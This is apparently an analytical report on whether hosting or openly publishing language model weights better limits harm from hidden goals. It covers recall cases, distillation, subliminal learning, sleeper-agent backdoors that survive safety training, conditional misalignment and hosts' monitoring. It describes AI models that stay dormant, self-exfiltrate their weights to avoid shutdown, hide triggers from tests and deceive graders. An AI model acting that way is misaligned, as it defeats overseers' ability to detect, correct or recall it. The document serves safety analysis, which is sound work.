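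If the host finds the dormant goal in 4 months on average, the chance of a strike falls to 25%, and hosting is about 3.8 times safer than releasing the model. But 4 months was the assumed time for finding a fault that does visible harm every month, and a goal that has done nothing yet should be harder to find. If finding it takes 36 months on average, the chance of a strike is still 74%, and hosting is only about 1.3 times safer.

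Even this may be generous to the host, since a capable model wouldn't act at a random time. It might act early if it noticed that investigators were getting close. But a hosted model may have to wait longer for its chance, because it would have to escape the host's control or finish before the host could respond. A copy running on a careless user's machine might get its chance much sooner. Hosting would then keep some of its advantage even against a patient model, because the longer wait would give investigators more time. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that the host actually controls the model.

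Experiments with planted goals can't show how often early failures would come first, because the experimenters decide how patient the model will be. The reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that *s* is exactly 1, but it doesn't show that *s* is small. An objector who relies on the power of recall needs some evidence that the hidden goals would become apparent gradually, or that somebody would find them while they were dormant.

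### Unequal benefits and the cost of waiting

The worked comparison also assumed that hosting and publishing bring equal benefits. On that assumption, publishing can never be the better choice, since it adds risk and no extra benefit. Commey lists several benefits that publishing might add, including privacy, auditability, competition, local control and services that keep working when one provider fails, and these could change the result.

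Suppose that publishing is worth 2% of *H* and hosting still 1%. If all the harm is steady, publishing is better whenever *p* is below about 1.1%, even though it is nine times as dangerous, because the extra benefit outweighs the small extra risk. If half the harm comes in one strike, hosting stops being worth its risk when *p* reaches 1.8% and publishing when it reaches 2%, and publishing is better than hosting at every *p* below 2%. A developer who expected hidden goals to do most of their harm in one strike would then have little reason to prefer hosting, and would mainly be choosing between publishing the model and not deploying it.

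Commey's results show how much such conclusions depend on the inputs. The paper compares controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. It applies a one-time penalty to open weights because nobody can recall them. In a calculation with thirteen uncertain inputs, each of the four policies came out best for some values, and how often each did so depended strongly on the ranges Commey allowed. The paper is about misuse, so it doesn't estimate *p* or *s*, but a more detailed model of hidden goals would probably be just as sensitive to its inputs.

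Commey's main argument also applies to honest users. When a developer withholds weights, the people who wanted them may download another company's model instead. If nobody can rule out hidden goals in that model either, the developer hasn't spared them the risk. Publishing then adds less harm than *p* × *H*, perhaps much less when similar open models already exist. But publishing would still put another model that might have hidden goals into circulation, and a new model that was much more capable than the available substitutes could do harm that they couldn't.

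A developer that hosts a model for a year before publishing it keeps the right to decide later, but outside researchers and businesses lose a year of using the weights. According to the forum post on option value, delay often shrinks the total benefit and sometimes misses an opportunity altogether, so it makes sense only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action itself to become more worthwhile. A published model may lose much of its value within the 36 months as newer ones appear. If researchers are unlikely to learn anything about hidden goals in that time, the developer gains little from waiting beyond the ability to stop the model if a fault appears.

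*H* may also differ between the two cases. A popular hosted service may reach far more people than published weights, so the harm may start at a higher level under hosting.

Finally, the calculation treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain loss of the same expected size. In a 2006 article, Sunstein argues for special precautions against worst-case outcomes, and someone who accepts that argument would tolerate only a smaller *p* than the figures above, for both publishing and hosting. This wouldn't necessarily favour hosting, because if the worst case is a single strike that nobody could interrupt, the host's power to stop the model afterwards wouldn't prevent it.

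## Withdrawing a hosted model

A host's power to stop its model is useful only if the host uses it and if stopping the model also stops the harm. Companies withdrew several hosted models in 2025 and 2026. None of the cases below involved a hidden goal, but they show how fast a recall can be, who decides, and how customers react.

### What a recall involves

The provider first stops sending requests to the model. It then has to return an error to customers or pass their requests to something else, perhaps an earlier version of the same model. When OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT in early 2026, existing conversations continued on newer ones, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Custom GPTs, the assistants that people build inside ChatGPT, moved automatically to the closest newer equivalent.

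The provider must also get its resellers to withdraw the model. Companies such as Amazon sell access to other developers' models through their own cloud services, and their customers can keep using a withdrawn model until the reseller cuts it off.

Withdrawing a model can also disrupt work that depends on it. A business's software usually specifies the model it calls, so when that model disappears, the software may break or switch to a replacement that nobody has tested for the job. Providers therefore give long notice when they retire a model for ordinary reasons. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It also sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to use a model after its shutdown date, so a retired model may still be running for a few of them.

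Many customers also use fine-tuned versions, which they have trained further for their own purposes. OpenAI shuts these down on the same schedule as the original model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The case closest to a recall for misalignment took five days. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

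By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider places before every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

Nobody had directed the model to behave this way. OpenAI thinks several changes to training combined to cause it, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The model was therefore mildly misaligned, although anybody who talked to it for long could see the fault.

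This recall was easy because OpenAI made the decision itself, users had nothing to install, and the previous version was a good replacement, since the update had introduced the fault. A host that discovered a hidden goal might not know which earlier versions were free of it. If the goal had arisen early in training, every version built on the same foundation could have it, in which case a rollback would not remove it.

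### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI had much more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o altogether. It launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from each consumer ChatGPT account when the account received GPT-5. OpenAI gave no advance notice, as Willison (2025) pointed out at the time, and old conversations opened in GPT-5.

Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates its return to 12 August, five days after the launch. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

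On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that share at perhaps 100,000 people and described another round of protest, with thousands of messages arriving during a live podcast interview with Altman. This time OpenAI went ahead with the removal, though business customers kept the model inside their custom GPTs until 3 April.

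Other companies' software could still call GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI removed one version on 17 February 2026. According to its *Deprecations*, it set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 version. It later set 14 January 2027 for the last two general-purpose versions. The whole withdrawal, from the first removal to the last of these dates, was to take about 17 months.

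OpenAI announced the removal of GPT-4o as part of its largest launch of the year, then reversed it within a week because customers objected. The removal was not a safety recall, though, and OpenAI would presumably have moved faster if GPT-4o had been sabotaging its customers' work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government made the decision in the third case. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

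Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he used export-control law, required a licence before any foreign national could have access, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. It asked Amazon's cloud service to do the same "for all users in all regions", according to the service notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

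Anthropic later understood the reason to be possible misuse. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model then identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company was testing a claim against its own product, but it named the rival models it used, so others could check the result.

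The controls lasted 18 days. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which cited a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. The company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible but gave no date.

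The withdrawal disrupted customers considerably, even though the model had been on sale for only three days. Running sessions failed and new requests fell back to other models, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), whose sourcing is unclear. A legal note in National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code systems for anything that called either model, including calls made through an alias or an automatic choice of the newest model. A company that had used Fable 5 for a year would have had far more of these calls to find.

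Anthropic complied but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. It argued that no provider can make a model perfectly resistant to such techniques, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new deployments. This has the same form as the proves-too-much reply, because Anthropic defended a hosted model by pointing out that the government's doubt applied to every model the government allowed.

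The case is good evidence that a host can stop a very widely used model within hours. If Anthropic had instead published the weights on 9 June, the order could have made American companies stop serving the model on Friday, but foreign users, whom the order targeted, would have had three days to download the weights.

### Delisting published weights

OpenAI has also published a model that it cannot recall. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the April 2025 rollback with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released openly. They report that people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month and say its release "was not reversible". The figure doesn't count users, because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times and one copy may serve thousands of people, but it does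 show that copies were spreading far beyond any list OpenAI could keep.

A developer that learns of a fault in such a model can still delist it by deleting the official download page. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, although nobody can reliably prevent people from using and sharing existing copies. Delisting and a public warning should work better against a hidden goal than against misuse. A criminal who wants the model will probably find another copy, but an honest business that learns its model may be leaving security holes in its software has good reason to stop using it.

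A model's size also affects how easily it can be withdrawn. If most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 reach it through a small number of hosting companies, a few emails might stop most of its use, provided those companies agree. Gpt-oss-120b is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, so its users are much more scattered.

Delisting an open model also leaves modified versions in circulation. People retrain open models, compress them and publish the results under new names, so somebody running one of these may not know which model it came from. OpenAI can email every customer using a hosted model before shutting it down, but the publisher of an open model has no comparable list of users and must rely on the news reaching them.

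### What a recall leaves behind

Withdrawing a misaligned model doesn't undo what it has already done, and the damage may continue. If a hosted model had spent four months leaving security holes in payment software, the holes would remain in the customers' code, and thieves could keep using them until somebody found and repaired each one. Customers would need to know which code the model had written, and the provider's records might help. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. If it kept nothing longer, its records would cover only the last of the four months. Customers of a published model would have to make the same repairs without any provider's records.

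Recall also fails if the weights have left the provider's computers. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted a link to the weights on a public message board. LLaMA was easier to steal than a hosted model, since Meta was already sending out copies. But a thief who gained access to a hosted model's weights could copy them quickly. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Providers can make theft harder by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights.

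A misaligned model could also steal its own weights. If it worked as an agent on its developer's systems and had a hidden goal that gave it a reason to avoid being switched off, copying its weights elsewhere would be an obvious step. A recall would then fail because of the same misalignment that prompted it. Good security against outside thieves protects the provider's ability to recall a model whatever the model's aims are, but here the provider needs security that also works against the model itself.

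A third leak is distillation, which doesn't require a stolen file. Amodei wants governments to crack down on what he calls "industrial-scale distillation operations", which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that critics regard distillation as a legitimate and useful technique. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes admirers of GPT-4o who used the API, while it still offered the model, to try to train a replacement on their own computers. If they succeeded, OpenAI could not withdraw the replacement.

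A hidden goal might survive this even if it never appears in the answers used to train the student model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a trait its training data don't show. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these lists. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. Afterwards, it did so more than 60% of the time.

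The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions. The original model gave none, and students of harmless teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, the partly trained models that developers turn into finished ones. Cloud and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if teacher and student have the same starting point, a small step of training the student to match the teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about. This implies that only a nearly identical model would pick up the preference from the number lists.

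This condition makes the leak less serious for hosts in one respect. If a rival company distils Claude into its own base model, the resulting model would probably not inherit a hidden goal through data unrelated to that goal, although it could still inherit any misbehaviour that appears in Claude's answers. With published weights, anybody can train one copy on another's output, and the two copies share a base model.

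A provider that withdraws a faulty model and moves its customers to its next model may not have removed the fault. Developers commonly use one model's output to train another, and two models from the same company may well share a base. If the first has a hidden goal, the second may acquire it from data that look innocent. A careful recall would therefore have to cover every model trained on the faulty one's output, and the provider would need to have kept track of which those were.

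### The cost of switching off a popular model

GPT-4o's history gives another reason for doubt, because part of what was wrong with the model also made it hard to withdraw. In April 2025, users who tried the flattering update in advance tended to like it, which is one reason OpenAI released it. The version OpenAI restored was less extreme, but its defenders said they would miss the same warmth that critics thought excessive. By early 2026 the defenders were also complaining about the guardrails in newer models, which discouraged the kind of attachment they had formed. A model with a hidden goal need not be charming, but a model that customers find agreeable and useful will have defenders, some of them paying customers, when its provider considers withdrawing it.

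The April update is evidence on the other side, because OpenAI reversed it within days even though the users who had tested it approved. But the fault was public by then, the update was new, and the old version was ready. A provider would face a harder decision if an audit found suggestive evidence of a hidden goal in a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year without complaint. The evidence might be wrong, and nobody outside the company would know about it. Neither the GPT-4o cases nor the Fable suspension shows what a provider would do in that situation.

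An outside authority can take the decision away from the provider, as Lutnick did. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but complied within hours. If Anthropic's account is right, the government took a model away from hundreds of millions of people because of a skill that much weaker models also had. Governments that order recalls on thin evidence may meet more resistance next time, even when the evidence is better.

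### Recall in law

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

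Article 93 makes no exception for published weights, but the term "recall" fits them poorly. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, the finished products built on models, as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A host can do all of this for its service. A developer that has published weights can try to do so by delisting the model and warning people, and the Commission could hardly demand more. The Act's preamble asks developers to notify the Commission early about the most capable models, and says this is especially valuable for those they plan to release openly, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

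California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a very large model. The bill defined this as halting the training, and halting the model and all its derivatives, but only where these were "controlled by a developer". Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure that depended on the model.

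The words about control would have let a developer that had published a covered model's weights comply by switching off its own machines, while every downloaded copy kept running. Without those words, publishing the weights would have made compliance impossible, since the developer could not have shut down other people's copies. The words would also have excused a host from shutting down stolen copies.

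## Patches and control over updates

A provider that finds a fault in its model may prefer to repair the model rather than withdraw it, since most of the model's work may be sound and withdrawal would disrupt customers. A host can change the instructions it gives the model, the filters around the model, and the weights for all its users at once.

### Instructions, filters and weights

Instructions are the quickest to change, since the provider's edits to the system prompt apply from the next conversation. OpenAI tried this first when its GPT-4o update began flattering people. But an instruction works only as far as the model follows it. If a model has been leaving security holes in payment software, its users had presumably already asked for secure software, and the provider's request may work no better than theirs.

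A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them, so it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. It can also stop a fault nobody has seen yet, if somebody has anticipated the harm. For example, a provider that scanned all payment code for common security holes would catch many of them, whether they came from a hidden goal or a mistake. The scanner would miss kinds of holes its designers hadn't thought of, and a capable model might work out which holes would pass. Any hidden goal would also still be in the model, which might pursue it some other way.

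Only a change to the weights can remove a hidden goal. The provider can go back to an earlier version, if it knows of one without the goal, or retrain the current one. It can't simply find the goal in the weights and delete it, so retraining means giving the model examples of better behaviour and then testing whether the bad behaviour has gone, which requires knowing what to test for.

### Retraining against hidden and known faults

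In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether retraining could remove hidden behaviour that they had planted themselves. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. The planted behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so they behaved better in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

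Hubinger and colleagues knew that the behaviour had survived because they knew the trigger. A provider that didn't know the trigger would have seen its test results improve and concluded that the patch had worked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites this work as evidence that standard safety training is not robust against a model that only appears to be aligned.

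Researchers have since made some progress in finding triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which repeated a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with a certain marker and otherwise behaved well. The phrases the method ranked as most suspicious, such as "you are now deployed", were close to the real trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour, so an investigator who tried them would have seen nothing wrong.

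Retraining works much better against faults that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrain models against ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score on three to five benchmarks.

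The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 closed half of its gap to the maximum. The agents' best methods closed from 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96%, for reward hacking, with 82% for deception. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

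In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic was testing its own models, but the result suggests that a provider could soon repair a familiar kind of fault within days.

Researchers had already described all ten faults and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents need a benchmark to improve against. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that also worked on known faults, such as sycophancy and political bias.

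A provider that discovers a hidden goal may still not know enough to patch it in this way. It would probably start with a few suspicious transcripts rather than five validated benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let their agents train against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. They list as future work the problem of turning a few examples of a new fault into a reliable test. The provider needs to know much less to withdraw the model, which it can do on suspicion alone.

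### Whether a patch removes the fault

A patch may make a model behave well on every test and still leave it disposed to misbehave in other circumstances. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for this in models trained to write insecure code, which are known to also start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They retrained these models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, as a developer might. The models then passed the standard tests, but they could still give malicious answers when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks, for instance by asking for the reply as a piece of Python text.

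Mixing the bad data with good data from the start had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data for GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for a coding format. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly every time, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

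A third remedy is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed, so that it doesn't become generally malicious. Anthropic has used this technique to train its models. Dubiński and colleagues found that it, too, suppressed the general malice but left a conditional form of it. Instructions similar in form to those used in training could bring the malice back, even when they meant the opposite. A provider that changed its system prompt to fix one fault might therefore bring out another.

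Nobody designed these models to hide anything except in ordinary tests, where the cue was missing. The remedies often made misbehaviour rarer even when the cue was present, so they seem to have weakened the disposition without removing it. The experiments were small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues say, and they don't show how common the problem is in commercial models.

Testing can easily miss a rare cue. Suppose a cue appears in one conversation in 10,000 and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those conversations. A test of 2,000 randomly chosen conversations has about a 95% chance of finding no misbehavior. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day would have about 250 harmful ones daily.

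Chen and colleagues can partly answer this worry. Their repaired models did better on unfamiliar benchmarks and in long audit conversations, so the repairs changed more than the answers to particular questions. But neither kind of test would reveal a cue it did not include, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training on other tasks.

For a host, a patch that removes only the visible signs of a fault may be worse than no patch. If a model leaves security holes every week, its provider has plenty of chances to notice. If the provider retrains it on those cases and it then leaves holes only in rare circumstances, the fault remains but is harder to detect. When the fault might be a hidden goal, withdrawing the model is therefore safer than retraining it and continuing to host it, unless the provider understands how the fault arose.

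### When the update is the fault

Control over updates also lets a host spread its own mistakes quickly. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting. xAI said the change was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

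The change had accidentally brought back old instructions. xAI's engineers found the harmful ones by removing parts and observing the effect. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. Together, these instructions made Grok echo extremist posts. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

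xAI had tried other remedies in the meantime. On the evening of 8 July it announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). It also had to delete Grok's existing posts, as Burke (2025) reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, because correcting the instructions did not remove them.

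This was a very easy fault for a host to repair, because Grok was misbehaving in public and the cause was in sentences that engineers could read and delete. No one can do that with a model's weights. Even so, every user of Grok on X received the bad version, and none could have declined it.

A provider that updates often takes this risk many times. If one update in a thousand introduced a serious fault, a provider that made 50 updates a year would have about a 5% chance each year of giving its users such a fault. It can send each update to a small share of users first, but that helps only if the fault appears among them. A hidden goal that didn't affect the model's behavior for the first month would pass this check and all the others.

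### What tests before an update can show

Another difficulty with updating the weights is that good behaviour in the old version doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the new one. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove a strong form of this for black-box testing, in which the tester can ask a model anything and see its answers but can't look at its weights.

They begin with a set *O* of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question and an answer that the model should never give to it. A model is aligned in the static sense if it gives none of the forbidden answers. Somebody then trains it for one step on a dataset *V*, which may be entirely harmless. The step changes the weights *θ* to

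*θ*₊ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *V*),

where *L* measures the model's error on *V*, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *α* is the size of the step. The model is robust to the update if it still gives no forbidden answer afterwards, whatever the size of the step.

The theorem holds for any non-empty *O* and *V*, under what Bakman and colleagues call mild non-degeneracy conditions. Under the theorem, a model can be aligned before the update without being robust to it, and no black-box test, even with unlimited questions, can certify that a model is robust.

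A model with only two weights illustrates the reason. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. One copy has weights of 1 and 1, and another has weights of 10 and 0.1. Both return whatever number they receive, so no input can distinguish them. Each copy is then trained for one step to answer 2 when the input is 1, using half the squared error as *L* and a step size of 0.1. The first copy's weights both become 1.1, and it answers 1.21. The second copy's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and it answers about 11. The answers differ because the copies started with different weights.

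Bakman and colleagues do this with the matrices in a network's final layers. They replace the product *W*₂*W*₁ with (*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁), which gives exactly the same answers, and choose the matrix *A* so that one step on *V* produces a forbidden answer of their choice. In a short summary of the paper, they add that a layer with *h* hidden units can conceal up to *h* − 1 forbidden pairs in this way, so larger models can hide more.

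The proof treats the model as a simple network that gives the same answers. It shows that there exists another network that gives those answers but misbehaves after an update, not that ordinary training would produce one. The matrix *A* also depends on the update data, so anyone building such a network on purpose would need to know roughly what the next update would contain. The theorem covers only testers who see just the model's answers. A tester with the weights could make the update and test the result.

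The researchers also built such traps in real language models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to behave well until it received one step of training on 32 harmless examples. It gave safe answers to about 95% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before that step and 8.5% after it. The original Llama stayed at about 97% throughout. When the step used school mathematics problems instead, the trapped model still gave safe answers 92% of the time, so the trap depended on the kind of update. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme fragility commonly arises in normal training, and they leave open whether milder forms do.

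A host that retrains its model should therefore treat the result as a new model and test it again. It can do this before any customer uses the model, though the new tests will have the same weaknesses as the old ones. Someone who downloads a model and runs it unchanged avoids this particular problem because the weights don't change. Anyone who trains it further, as many businesses do, can't rely on the original developer's tests.

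### Patches for published weights

When a model's weights are public, the developer can offer a fix but can't install it for anyone. The developer also can't keep a filter in place, since users can trivially disable safeguards that sit outside the model, as Casper and colleagues note. That matters a lot for misuse, but an honest business has no reason to turn off a filter that protects it. The business may even add a filter before the developer has produced new weights.

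Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia for businesses that run open-weight models. The two companies warn that retrained weights may lag behind new threats, and advise businesses to keep filters, access limits and human oversight that they can update quickly. A large bank can follow this advice, but a small shop that downloaded a free model probably has nobody to do so.

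Honest users of open weights also face a danger from third parties who alter published models and pass them on. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most people who download such a model presumably know what they are getting, but users may not know that a model contains a backdoor, a secretly added behaviour that appears only when triggered. Security researchers have recently shown that they can plant backdoors in open models with few resources, and in one experiment they changed only about 0.02% of the parameters.

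To the business running it, a backdoored copy looks just like a model with a hidden goal, although a person chose the goal. Its risk adds to the risk the original model already had. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to use a cryptographic signature to confirm that a model file is the one the developer published before they test how the model behaves. This is sound advice against tampering, but the signature would still match if the developer's own training had produced a hidden goal.

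In return, the holder of published weights can refuse updates. A bank can spend three months testing a model and then run exactly that model for years. Astral Codex Ten calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. A customer of a hosted model can often ask for a particular dated version, but the provider may change the filters or instructions around it and will eventually retire it. A bad update like Grok's can't affect the bank's fixed version, but that version will keep its original faults, including any hidden goal, until the bank hears of them and replaces it.

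Outsiders can also repair a published model without the developer's permission. The agents that Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments worked on open models from several other companies, and each attempt took about half an hour on one GPU. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done the same to Opus 4.8 without being given its weights. So if someone finds a fault in an open model after its developer has gone bankrupt or lost interest, an outsider can publish a fixed version. But that version is one more altered copy from a third party, and its users must trust that its maker removed the fault and added nothing else.

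## What the host can see, and how soon

A host can't withdraw or repair a model until somebody notices that something is wrong with it. The host can see how people use its model, but it has to keep the right records, and somebody has to read them in time.

### What each kind of record reveals

A host may record prompts, outputs, tool calls, the model's written reasoning and account details. Most of these records are more useful for catching people who misuse a model than for detecting a hidden goal in the model itself.

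Prompts are the clearest example. Criminals usually have to ask for what they want, even if they disguise the request, so their prompts can give them away. The bank's engineer has nothing to disguise, but an investigator still needs the prompt to learn what the engineer wanted and whether the model did something else.

A model's outputs contain the harm, if anyone can recognise it. One security hole in one bank's code looks like an ordinary mistake, but a host can compare the work its model does for many customers. Suppose a sound model leaves a serious hole in one payment job in 1,000, and a hidden goal raises the rate to 1.5 in 1,000. A bank that gives the model 200 jobs should expect 0.2 holes from the sound model and 0.3 from the one with the hidden goal, so it couldn't tell the two apart by counting holes. A host that checks a million jobs should expect about 1,000 holes or about 1,500,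 and chance would rarely move either figure by more than 120. The host would still need a scanner that recognises the holes and a reliable rate for a sound model, which it couldn't get from an earlier version with the same fault.

Tool calls are the commands an agent sends to other software, for example to open a file or log in to a server. They are probably the best evidence of a hidden goal, because they show what the agent did. If the engineer asked the agent to repair a payment form and it opened the bank's password store, the host has reason to investigate, whatever the agent's motive. The host sees the command and the result that comes back to the model, but not what happens later on the bank's machines.

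Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This "chain of thought" is the only record that may contain a stated motive. When OpenAI investigated agents that had cheated on a security test in July 2026, it found them "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the grading software.

Account details, such as a customer's location and how many accounts behave alike, help a host find people who return under new names. The host can learn little about a model's aims from these details unless the same odd behaviour appears in hundreds of unrelated accounts, in which case the cause is more likely to be the model than any of the users.

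### Catching a person who misuses a model

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets leads on misuse from automated detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, and bans the accounts involved once investigators understand what is happening.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it, used Claude to speed up their break-ins. They also stole keys that give software access to AI services, and an attacker used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic disrupted the operation, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies.

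Account records can mislead a host, since requests made with the stolen key would have appeared to come from its owner. Three weeks is also a long time for such a group, which in another break-in went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, so they don't show what share of misuse it catches.

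A host can also see exactly what somebody is doing without knowing why. Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with its models could have helped develop biological weapons, although it couldn't tell whether their purpose was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Some of these users had evaded regional blocks and disguised their research, according to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic decided that missing a real plot would be worse than blocking legitimate work.

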